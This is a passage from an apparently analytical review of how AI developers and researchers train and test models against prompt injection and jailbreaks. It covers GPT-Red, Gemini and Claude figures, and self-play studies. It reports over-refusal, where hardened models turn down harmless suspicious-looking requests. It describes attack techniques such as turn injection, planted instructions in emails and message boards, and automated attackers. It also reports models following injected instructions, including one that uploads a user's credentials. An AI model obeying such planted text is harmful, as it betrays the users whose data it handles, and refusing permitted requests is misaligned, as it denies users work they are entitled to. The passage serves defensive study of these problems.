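Neither the paper nor the announcement reports an ablation of GPT-5.6, so readers have to infer the effect of training against GPT-Red from comparisons between releases. The paper does compare different attackers, but in an experiment on a smaller GPT-5-series model.

OpenAI's case rests mainly on its series of releases. Over six months, the company trained increasingly strong predecessors of GPT-Red, used their attacks to train each new model, and saw robustness rise each time. One would expect this pattern if the training worked, but also if each release reasoned better, had more training on the instruction hierarchy and learned from more attacks of other kinds, all of which may well be true.

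On the older test of attacks in connected apps, OpenAI's scores rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2, which left little room for improvement. It is unclear whether training on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors contributed to this jump. That training began with GPT-5.2 according to OpenAI's paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to its announcement, which would mean the jump came from something else. On the test with stronger attacks in search results and function calls, scores rose more evenly, from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.568, 0.697 and then 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

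The jailbreak results are better evidence that training on attacks improved resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI concentrated this training on prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted them no better than GPT-5.5 did. A general increase in ability or caution would probably have produced some gain against jailbreaks too. This evidence is limited because OpenAI calls its jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive", and because a model can become better at ranking instructions without becoming better at judging harm. It also can't separate GPT-Red's contribution from that of any other injection attacks in the training data.

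Model size doesn't seem to explain the results either. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, and GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded on 3.77 percent of attempts against Sol, the largest, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna, the smallest. If greater ability protected a model from attacks, Sol should have had the lowest rate. The differences are small, though, and Luna had the lowest score of the three on search results and function calls. A smaller model may also fail to carry out some attacks that it falls for, and OpenAI doesn't report how often each model could complete the attacker's task if a user asked for it directly.

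A test against a fresh attacker is also missing. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to train and then test GPT-5.6. The live test was adaptive in that GPT-Red could revise its attacks, but its weights were no longer changing. The results against GPT-5.6 Terra in *Climbing the Hill* showed that an attacker that keeps learning can do much better.

OpenAI's researchers argue that outsiders will struggle to build an attacker as strong as theirs. Choquette-Choo told MIT Technology Review that training one is not trivial, and the team had worked on GPT-Red for more than a year with OpenAI's computing resources. They may be right about an all-round attacker, but an outsider doesn't need one to break a single product. In Go, the successful attackers used a small fraction of the computing power used to train their targets.

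### Whether GPT-5.6 became less useful

OpenAI says in its announcement that it thoroughly tested general ability, used specially designed tests for over-refusal, and concluded that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected". Neither the announcement nor the paper gives the scores. Wallace and colleagues list over-refusal among their measures but report only robustness.

Other figures give some evidence that GPT-5.6 is not overly cautious or weaker overall. On a test of answers for clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 51.8. On harmless biology questions that might look dangerous, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusals 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next flagship.

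These scores don't rule out a small loss in performance from training against GPT-Red, because other improvements in the release could have outweighed it. Only the missing ablation could reveal such a loss. OpenAI's March experiment on GPT-5 Mini made the comparison directly, and hardening came with small drops in how often people or graders preferred the model's answers.

Questions about biology also don't test the kind of refusal this training is most likely to cause. The relevant case is the landlord's form, which contains instructions that Maria wants her assistant to follow. A model rewarded for ignoring instructions in outside material might ignore these too. OpenAI may have included such cases in its over-refusal tests, but it has not described them.

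The printed examples also suggest that GPT-5.6 can resist an attack and still answer the user's question. In one, the user asks how much an item on Apple's balance sheet changed between two dates, and the search result contains an instruction to upload the user's credentials. GPT-5.3-Codex gives the correct answer, $0.8 billion, but also uploads the credentials. GPT-5.6 gives the same answer without uploading anything. The attack in this example, however, has no bearing on the user's question.

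### Gaps that OpenAI acknowledges

Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". They name three areas in which GPT-Red has had less training: images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks.

MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is not good at attacks that involve a back-and-forth with the target, which human attackers would find easy. This gap may matter most for chatbots. In the published GPT-Red tests on GPT-5.6, the attacker controls only one message, but a customer trying to talk a shop's chatbot out of its rules can start with innocent questions, see how it responds and build up to the real request. The 0.05 percent figure for direct injections doesn't cover this kind of attack.

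Attackers can use images to target agents that work through screenshots. GPT-Red can produce some convincing attack images, including a coffee-shop receipt with a harmful web address worked into the design. But OpenAI has not given a separate figure for GPT-5.6's resistance to attacks in images.

To address these gaps, OpenAI continues to use human testers and outside companies, and it runs filters and monitoring around the model. It also gives GPT-Red an attack that a person devised and asks for all the variations. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the results "very promising" in the same article and expects human expertise to remain important. She would like to know where human testing is most needed, which the published success rates don't show.

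### Results after July 2026

OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 into ChatGPT in August. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that update, the new Sol scores 1.000 on attacks in connected apps. OpenAI describes it as on a par with earlier models for quick answers, which had already scored 0.998 or higher. OpenAI ran these safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which cover the vast majority of use in ChatGPT, whereas the GPT-Red paper tested models at roughly high reasoning. If GPT-5.6 resists injections by working out where an instruction came from, it may resist less well when it has little time to think, and a test that every recent model passes can't detect this.

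GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI says it continued to scale up the GPT-Red approach when training the model. The system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests. The figures for Sol on GPT-Red's direct attacks come from the August update to the earlier card.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, successes per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
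| GPT-Red's direct injections, successes per query | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Gray Swan's recorded attacks, chance of a success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Planted instructions on a message board, runs in which the model followed them | 52% | 0% |

The summer's gain therefore persisted and grew. On GPT-Red's indirect injections, Astra fails about one-eighteenth as often as Sol. Sol's rate exactly matches the one OpenAI published in August, which suggests that OpenAI reused the earlier results and perhaps the earlier attacker. If it reused the attacker, which had trained against nothing newer than GPT-5.5, then Astra was tested against an attacker two models behind.

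The third row matters more because its attacks came from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents, selected 1,810 attacks from its contests of early 2026. They cover coding, operating a computer through its screen, and using other tools. An attacker had a 27.0 percent chance of success against Sol within 15 attempts, averaged over the harmful actions tested.

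Sol had a perfect score on the human attacks of 2025, but within months, attacks from newer contests were getting through again. The tests also differ in that the 2025 attacks arrived only through function calls, while the newer test allows repeated tries. But if Sol had learned to disregard instructions in outside material whatever their wording, a few months of new attacks and some extra tries should not have made so much difference.

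Astra's improvement was also smaller on the outside test. Its chance of failing within 15 attempts was a little under a third of Sol's, while its failure rate per query on GPT-Red's indirect attacks was one-eighteenth of Sol's. The different units explain only a little of that gap if every scenario carried the same risk. Under that assumption, Sol's 27.0 percent within 15 attempts would correspond to about 2.1 percent per attempt, and Astra's 8.5 percent to about 0.6 percent, a 3.5-fold reduction. More likely, Astra, like Sol, gained most against the attacker closest to its training. OpenAI also notes that Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, but doesn't say whether Sol had the same protection, so even the smaller gain may come partly from the safeguards.

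The most surprising result comes from the message-board test, which OpenAI doesn't present as a test of prompt injection. An agent with a browsing task finds a simulated message board, where planted messages encourage it to disclose private information or approve access that it shouldn't. Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra never followed them. OpenAI built the test to study unwanted communication between agents and revised it repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52 percent figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Still, a message on a board is outside material, and a model that ranked its sources properly would not follow its instructions. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 96 percent of GPT-Red's indirect attempts but followed the planted instructions about half the time, apparently because GPT-Red's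 scenarios hadn't included this kind of approach.

OpenAI has retired the two older injection tests, saying that recent models score too close to the maximum to be usefully compared. That was true of the test on connected apps, but Sol scored only 0.910 in July on the test covering search results and function calls. Readers could have used that second test to follow progress since GPT-5.1.

OpenAI has started to test resistance to jailbreaks partly with attackers it didn't use in training, which is a better design. An attacker that supplied no training data wrote half of the recorded jailbreaks in Astra's tests. Another test used live attackers over several turns. OpenAI says these attackers were also absent from training and "quite different" from those used in it. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. OpenAI notes that the recorded jailbreaks make its older models look worse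 because they came from attempts to break those models. The live test doesn't have that flaw, and OpenAI never supplied evidence like it for GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection.

The most recent results concern dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle a user's email and other accounts. Because dots read new messages without being asked, OpenAI tested them with an internal version of GPT-Red that had information about their tools and the rules for when they must ask the user's permission. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised one email in response to the dot's behaviour, and none of 2,638 valid attempts succeeded.

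The 2,638 failed attempts came from 100 chains of revisions, and with no successes in 100 chains, the upper 95 percent bound is 3 percent of chains. If the attempts had been independent, the bound would be about 0.1 percent per attempt. The bound for the inboxes is also 3 percent. Earlier attacks in an inbox may have helped the dot resist later ones, since an agent that has just spotted several fraudulent emails has reason to suspect the next. OpenAI doesn't report how well the dots handled the 334 harmless messages, so over-caution could account for some of the result.

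Human testers had more success. They found dots resistant to hidden instructions and malicious attachments, but their first round exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and found that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It released dots while still working on other known vulnerabilities, which it considered acceptable because an attacker could exploit them only under certain conditions.

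## What Google and Anthropic report about Gemini and Claude

Google was training Gemini on machine-written attacks more than a year before OpenAI announced GPT-Red. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., May 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Unlike GPT-Red, Google's attackers were search programs that did not learn by self-play.

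### Gemini's first hardening, in 2025

The test resembled Maria's case. A Gemini agent could read and send email, and the conversation contained private information about the user. The attacker controlled text that the agent would retrieve, and succeeded if the agent sent the private information to the attacker's address.

Shi and colleagues used four automated attacks. In actor-critic, a language model proposes a text, and the program uses the target's probability of complying to guide the next proposal. Beam search starts from a blunt request, adds random tokens and keeps those that raise that probability. Tree of attacks with pruning, which other researchers had designed for jailbreaks, develops several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones, without using probabilities. In linear generation, a language model also writes the candidates. Actor-critic and beam search had an advantage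 over most attacks on a live product, because someone attacking one would rarely see the target's probabilities.

Google then fine-tuned Gemini on attacks these programs had produced. In each training example, the correct response was to ignore the planted instruction and do what the user had asked. Google DeepMind (2025) said it automated the search because finding weaknesses by hand is slow and the models change quickly. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google also wanted variety, because a model trained on hand-written attacks may not resist ones it hasn't seen.

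Shi and colleagues found that the hardening worked less well against attack programs that could adapt to the hardened model than against attacks made beforehand. Nasr and colleagues later found the same pattern with Meta-SecAlign. Google DeepMind nevertheless called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family to date, which can be true even if a determined attacker still succeeds. Comparing Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0 also has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison, since the two generations differed in much more than training against injections.

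### An attacker rewarded for new techniques

By 2026 Google had changed its attacker's goal. Damianakis and Psounis, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), write that Google rewards the attacker for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the model rather than rewording old ones.

Suppose the attacker discovers that Maria's assistant obeys text formatted as an error message from its email tool. If the attacker is rewarded only for success, it can change the error number and earn the reward again. Thousands of training examples might then teach the assistant a lot about fake error messages but nothing about forged reasoning. Google's scheme gives a much smaller reward for the second fake error message than for the first example of a different kind of attack. It rewards variety directly, whereas OpenAI tried to get variety indirectly by making GPT-Red face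 many targets with different weaknesses.

A developer who does this has to decide what counts as a different technique. Damianakis and Psounis object that the leading developers draw their attack strategies from unpublished lists, or from lists partly tailored to one target, so outsiders can't compare the range of strategies their attackers use. Damianakis and Psounis have an interest in saying so, since they propose their own taxonomy as the common standard, but the complaint is fair, because outsiders can't tell whether a "new" technique is a new way of exploiting the model or only a new entry on Google's list.

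Rewarding novelty also gives an attacker less incentive to refine techniques it has already found, so a target trained on its unrefined attacks may still fail against refined ones. The exploring version of ASPIRE, for instance, succeeded less often than the refining version. Google would need to reward both novelty and refinement, and the published accounts don't establish how it balances them.

### What one neglected technique can hide

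Google's own testing illustrates the problem that the new reward is meant to address. Damianakis and Psounis take two figures from the same Google report, both for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model that came out shortly before Gemini 4 Argon. The model withstood an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60 percent of a set of tool-use scenarios. When the testers confined the attacker to one technique, turn injection, it did so in only 36 percent of the same scenarios.

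Turn injection makes planted text look like a new turn in the conversation. In the furniture shop's email, the planted text might make it look as though the email had ended and Maria had started typing again. In PIATLAS, turn injection counts as a false source.

This result seems odd because the general attacker could also use turn injection, so with a perfect search it would have broken at least as many scenarios as the specialist. Instead, it broke 40 of every 100 scenarios while the specialist broke 64, which means at least 24 were broken only by the specialist. At most 36 percent of the scenarios were therefore safe, but a developer who had run only the general attack would have reported 60 percent.

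One likely cause is that a general attacker spreads its attempts over many techniques. If turn injection works on a given scenario 5 percent of the time, an attacker that uses it for all 150 attempts is almost certain to succeed, while one that divides its attempts evenly among 30 techniques uses it five times and has about a 23 percent chance of succeeding with it. An adaptive attacker doesn't divide its attempts evenly, but it can easily abandon a technique after a few failures.

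The same caution applies to GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red is a general attacker and its low success rates don't rule out a technique that would do much better if an attacker concentrated on it. Developers can check for such a technique with few resources by testing each one separately, with its own budget. Google deserves credit for doing this and for publishing an unflattering number.

### How much better Gemini 4 is

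Gemini 4 Argon appears to be much more resistant. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a review of the safety report, quotes Google's summary that the model "significantly outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests" of prompt injection. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an Italian news report on the release, reports that the model follows injected instructions in 0.7 percent of cases.

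That figure is hard to interpret, because the article doesn't specify how many attempts were allowed or whether the figure counts attempts or scenarios. Google's summary adds only that the model resisted attacks in most test scenarios. Mowshowitz rates the model's resistance as world class, but he complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant, and that Google switched the comparison model between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example concerns sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, rather than injection.

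It would also matter whether the tests included the protections that Google puts around the model, because an attack success rate measured with them in place would be weak evidence of what adversarial training had done to the model. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes these protections using the example of an agent that looks into a user's high electricity bill. Separate classifiers scan emails and web pages for injections before the agent's planning model reads them. Fixed rules limit which web addresses the agent can open or send information to. Another program checks each proposed action and asks the user to confirm important ones.

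### Anthropic's figures with and without safeguards

Anthropic has been more explicit about this distinction. For its Claude browser extension, it published attack success rates for the model alone, with the original safeguards, and with improved ones. The models date from 2025. The attacker, which Anthropic calls "Best-of-N", tries and combines techniques already known to work, and it had 100 attempts in each test environment. The rates are the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments in which at least one did.

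| Model | Model alone | With original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Anthropic's improved safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks more than the change of model did. Without safeguards, the rate was about two fifths lower for Opus 4.5 than for Sonnet 4. Adding the improved safeguards to Opus 4.5 cut its rate by more than four fifths. Together, these changes reduced the rate about tenfold, from 13.8 percent for Sonnet 4 alone to 1.4 percent for the protected Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had published only those two figures, readers could have credited the whole improvement to the model.

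Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, but these came from only 22 to 32 environments if the attacker used all 100 attempts in each.

The results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate figures for different kinds of work, two of which VentureBeat reported. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

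Those last two percentages match breaking 11 and then 8 of 14 scenarios. If the test was that small, the apparent benefit of the safeguards came from three scenarios and could be chance. The figures also suggest that some scenarios were much harder to break than others. If every scenario had carried the same 17.8 percent risk on each independent attempt, the attacker would have reached 78.6 percent after about eight attempts, not 200.

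Anthropic reported far lower rates when it released Claude Opus 5 in July. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026), no attack against the browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If the test set is representative, the upper 95 percent confidence bound is about 2.3 percent of such scenarios. This is a strong result, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that the problem is solved.

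Anthropic again used adaptive attackers to test Claude Opus 5.5, its September model. Damianakis and Psounis quote the system card's warning that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". They also describe the coding and computer-use tests as deliberately favoring the attacker, who knows what the user has asked for and can try many times. A real attacker usually has to guess what the user will ask the assistant to do, and risks discovery with each failed attempt.

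### Who writes the attacks that train Claude

Anthropic trains Claude itself to resist injections. In its account of the browser extension, the company says it exposes Claude to injections in simulated web pages and uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for recognising them and refusing to comply.

That describes the target's side of the training, but not whether people, templates, a prompted model or a trained attacker wrote the injections. The Best-of-N attacker doesn't answer this question, because Anthropic describes it as a way of testing the finished model, and because combining known techniques is a search that needs no learning. Anthropic's models score well, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic has a counterpart to GPT-Red.

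Claude's results therefore aren't evidence for or against training with a learned attacker. They would support OpenAI's approach if Anthropic used a learned attacker, but if it used hand-written attacks, they would show that a developer can get very good results without anything like GPT-Red. The improvement from one Claude release to the next is too large and too consistent to be an accident of testing, so something in how a developer builds a model can make a large difference to how hard it is to attack.

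### When the user pastes in the attack

Anthropic also reports that this kind of training can backfire. According to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite the Opus 5.5 system card, when Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, early snapshots (versions saved partway through training) became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted into the conversation.

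Suppose Maria pastes the furniture shop's email into the chat and asks for a summary, instead of connecting the assistant to her inbox. The shop still wrote the same hidden line, but it now arrives inside Maria's own message. An assistant that has learned to distrust instructions in tool results has no reason to apply that lesson here.

This would explain why the snapshots failed to improve, but not why they got worse. The training may have taught them to use an instruction's location as a shortcut for deciding whether to follow it. If every attack in training sits in a tool result and every instruction that earns a reward sits in the user's message, a model can score perfectly by obeying whatever is in the user's message. The training would have strengthened that rule, which fails when the user pastes in text that contains an attack.

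The finding complicates the idea, drawn from Ye and colleagues, that a model is safest when it correctly identifies the role of each piece of text. A snapshot that classed the pasted email as part of the user's message got the role right but wrongly treated everything in that message as Maria's wish. The instruction hierarchy has the same problem, because it ranks messages by the channel they arrive through, and a user can paste a stranger's words into a trusted channel. The model has to determine who wrote the text and what Maria wants done with it.

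Anthropic found the problem in early snapshots, so the released model may not have it. Still, a developer who tested only tool results would have seen the attack success rate fall and concluded that the training had worked. GPT-Red's indirect attacks are also mostly placed in tool results, so OpenAI's figures for them can't be used to determine whether GPT-5.6 developed a similar weakness.

### Why the companies' figures can't be ranked

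The companies' figures are not directly comparable. Attacks succeeded in 40 percent of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 3.77 percent of GPT-Red's indirect attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, and in none of 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5. Google's attacker had 150 attempts at each scenario, OpenAI divided successes by queries, and all three companies used different tasks. Each company also chose its own attacker, and a stronger attacker will produce worse figures for an equally robust model. The choice of task alone can change the result greatly, as Opus 4.6's results ranged from no successful attacks to 78.6 percent depending on the task.

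A shared test removes some of these problems. Gray Swan, the company whose contests supplied attacks for OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, also has a benchmark of indirect injections that Anthropic used for Opus 5. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces the results, which give an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
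|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2 percent for Opus 5 and 0.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

Claude's lead in this table is large enough that a fairer test would be unlikely to reverse it, but the exact ratios are less reliable. OpenAI reports 27.0 percent for Sol on Gray Swan attacks within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0 percent in this table. That is more than a third higher, and the difference is larger than the gap between Sol and Muse Spark, even though the two tests are described in almost the same way. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks, reasoning settings or safeguards.

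Difficulty also changes between editions of a benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test of very strong attacks. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. They succeeded more often against GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, at rates as high as 92 percent. Comparing the 33.6 percent for Opus 4.5 with the 2.0 percent for Opus 5 therefore means comparing two tests as well as two models.

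The safest comparisons are between models from the same company in the same table, and the most important one here is between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 had trained on attacks from a weaker version of GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 on attacks from the full version. Gray Swan's attacks had a success rate 0.8 percentage points lower against GPT-5.6. Other changes OpenAI made between the releases could also have contributed to this difference, which is probably too small to distinguish from chance.

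The result comes from a competitor of OpenAI, which had an incentive to publish a table in which its own models lead. That incentive might have affected the gap between Claude and GPT, but it is less likely to have hidden an improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, since both faced the same benchmark and the same number of attempts. The test also left room for improvement, because a fifth of attacks still succeeded within the budget, whereas OpenAI's own test on connected apps had become too easy to show any. The training may have helped more in the releases before GPT-5.5, and Astra later did much better than Sol in OpenAI's table. But the model that OpenAI presented as proof of what GPT-Red could do showed almost no gain on this outside test.

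## Controlled comparisons of trained and fixed attackers

Comparisons between OpenAI's releases can't isolate what GPT-Red contributed. Experiments on smaller models come closer, because researchers can train several copies of one model and change only the source of the attacks.

### How far a prompted attacker gets

Guo et al. hardened GPT-5 Mini with an attacker that could test its drafts on the target but never learned. Across 16 tests, the model's average robustness rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, so its failures fell by more than 60 percent. An attacker that doesn't learn can still be strong, since according to He et al., a model free to rewrite its attacks over hundreds of queries is often more successful than one limited to a list of rewriting rules.

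In the most convincing of these tests, Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers to attack the models, let them revise their attacks, and paid a bounty for success. The workers succeeded in 36.2 percent of 271 assignments against the original model and 11.7 percent of 265 against the hardened one. They also made more attempts against the hardened model, averaging 52 per assignment compared with 33. The hardened model had not been trained against these workers, but the assignments covered only the 19 kinds of task in its training set.

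The resistance carried over unevenly to other tests. The attacks in training targeted only simple rules, but on OpenAI's own test of prompt injections against agents, the share of attacks resisted rose from 44 to 100 percent. On CyberSecEval 2, an external benchmark, the score rose only from 88 to 91 percent. Resistance to users who contradicted the system message improved from 84 to 95 percent, while the score for developers who contradicted it stayed at 86 percent.

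The training even reduced unsafe answers to requests for harmful content, from 6.6 to 0.7 percent, provided that the system message contained a safety policy. A written policy turns a jailbreak into a conflict between instructions, which is the kind of problem the model was trained on.

Training mostly preserved the model's usefulness, apart from the small drops in chat quality, but this depended on the tasks that penalised needless refusals. A developer who looked only at robustness would have chosen the worse model, because without those tasks average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7 percent, while the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent.

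Guo and colleagues compared the hardened model with the original, not with a copy that had the same amount of extra training without attacks. They also ran a test that OpenAI has not reported for GPT-5.6, in which they froze the hardened model and trained a new attacker against it. The attacker started as a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails, and its success rate began low and climbed throughout training. Hardening the model against a prompted attacker had therefore left weaknesses that a learning attacker could find. Guo and colleagues end by asking what would happen if the attacker and the model learned at the same time.

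### OpenAI's comparison of three attackers

Wallace and colleagues studied that question using the same tasks and a smaller GPT-5-series model as the target. They trained the target against a prompted attacker with frozen weights, a frozen attacker that could also query the target, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The self-play target improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The team published the result as a graph without stating the final rates, so readers can't tell exactly how large its lead was.

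This is OpenAI's only published evidence that training the attacker makes the target harder to attack than prompting the attacker does. Its main weakness is the choice of test attacks. The robustness score is an average over six sets of direct injections, and OpenAI's trained attackers wrote four of them. A fifth mixes attacks from self-play runs, frozen attackers and simple repeated sampling. The sixth, from the password game Tensor Trust, is the only one from outside the company. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the machine-written sets are closer to what their training produces.

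A target trained against a trained attacker has an advantage when most of the test attacks come from other trained attackers. Suppose the self-play target beats its nearest rival by 12 percentage points on the four sets from trained attackers and ties on the other two. Its average lead would be 8 points, even though it is no better against other kinds of attackers. Separate Tensor Trust scores for the three targets would show whether this happened.

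The paper also gives no usefulness scores for the three targets, so the most robust one may simply have refused the most requests. It does not report that the three runs used equal compute. Updating an attacker takes more compute than prompting one, and a developer could use the difference to run more queries with the frozen attacker.

In the same series of runs, the attacker kept beating earlier versions of the target while gaining new skills, which is a plausible reason why self-play would help. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the target it trained against but did worse against others and was more likely to rely on a few tricks. They don't publish figures for this, but Liu and colleagues found a similar narrowing. An attacker with a wider range of attacks should train the target better, though that range doesn't prove that the target learned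 more.

### Self-play against a fixed set of attacks

The academic studies report numbers, but they cover jailbreaks and much smaller models. Liu and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights. One version learned from a fixed set of attacks, and another played both attacker and target. The researchers then repeated both kinds of training with ordinary chat examples mixed in to preserve the model's conversational quality. The first four rows of this table give the percentage of recorded jailbreaks that succeeded.

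| Test | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-play | Fixed attacks, with chat examples | Self-play, with chat examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 51.4 | 27.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| DAN | 21.7 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Harmless but suspicious requests answered (%) | 99.2 | 98.3 | 95.5 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
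| Chat comparisons won (%) | 36.9 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 35.5 | 38.1 |

Without the chat examples, self-play training roughly halved the attack success rate on three tests and cut it by two thirds on DAN, compared with training on fixed attacks. But both models became much worse at ordinary conversation. With the chat examples, which any real product would need, self-play cut the success rate by only a quarter to a third on three tests and had no advantage on DAN. The self-play model also refused 3.1 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 1.2 percent for the model trained on fixed attacks.

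Self-play and fixed attacks used about the same amount of computing when training included chat examples. Liu and colleagues timed both on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and self-play took 3 hours 32 minutes while fixed attacks took 3 hours 35 minutes. Without chat examples, self-play took 44 to 48 percent longer. So self-play's largest advantages in the table come from the comparison in which it also used more computing.

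The recorded jailbreaks came from outside the training runs, which makes them a better test than the one in OpenAI's experiment. Liu and colleagues also tried live attackers. PAIR, a program in which a language model keeps revising a jailbreak, succeeded 21.8 percent of the time against the original 14-billion-weight model and 10.8 percent against the self-play version. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded 76 percent of the time against the original and 66 percent against the self-play version. These results show that self-play training helped against live outside attackers, but they don't show whether it helped more than training on fixed attacks would have, because the only comparison is with the original model.

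### Separating new attacks from a learning attacker

In self-play, unlike training on a fixed set of attacks, the attacks are new each time and the attacker learns. Paulus and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by including an attacker that kept writing new attacks but learned only to format them correctly. Their target was Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker was a separate model, an arrangement that *MAGIC* (2026) also favours.

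The table gives the percentage of recorded jailbreaks that succeeded. The last two rows keep the trained attacker but change another part of the method.

| Version of the target | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Trained attacker | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Trained attacker, judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
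| Trained attacker, no averaging of recent weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The fixed attacker achieved most of the hardening, including nearly all of the improvement on HarmBench, 87 percent of it on WildJailbreak and 82 percent on DAN. Training the attacker halved the remaining successes on WildJailbreak, which would matter to anyone running the model. But two other choices mattered more: whether the judge compared two answers or scored them separately, and whether the attacks and answers used in training came from a running average of each model's recent weights or from the latest weights alone. A developer who trains the attacker but sets up the rest of the training poorly could easily end up with a model that is easier to attack than one trained well against a fixed attacker.

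This is also the fairest of the comparisons. Every run had the same limit of 48 hours or 1,000 training steps, and neither attacker wrote the test attacks. The target's usefulness hardly differed. It scored 30.7 on instruction following with the trained attacker and 29.9 with the fixed one. On a chat benchmark, it scored 61.3 and 61.8, respectively.

The full method also did well against live attack programs that were not used in training. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0 to 7.2 percent, and tree of attacks with pruning, one of the programs Google used, fell from 48.8 to 10.0 percent. However, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, the comparison between a trained and a fixed attacker uses recorded attacks. Neither study tests whether a target trained against a learning attacker has a larger advantage over one trained against a fixed attacker when attacks can adapt, which it might, because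 it has already faced an adapting attacker.

The results also don't hold equally well for every model. When Paulus and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6 to 6.4 percent, but the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.8 to 69.9 percent. Much of the model's safety therefore came from refusing suspicious-looking requests, including harmless ones. On DAN, the attack success rate fell only from 49.3 to 42.0 percent.

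The choice of grader may matter as much as the choice of attacker. Liu and colleagues reported that self-play cut the DAN success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0 to 22.2 percent. Paulus and colleagues tested weights supplied by Liu's team and measured 36.3 percent both before and after self-play. They used a different judge, which scored harmfulness rather than refusal, and the weights may not have been the same version. The disagreement between the two teams is larger than the 4.7-point difference that Paulus and colleagues found between their own trained and fixed attackers on that test.

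### From small models to a flagship

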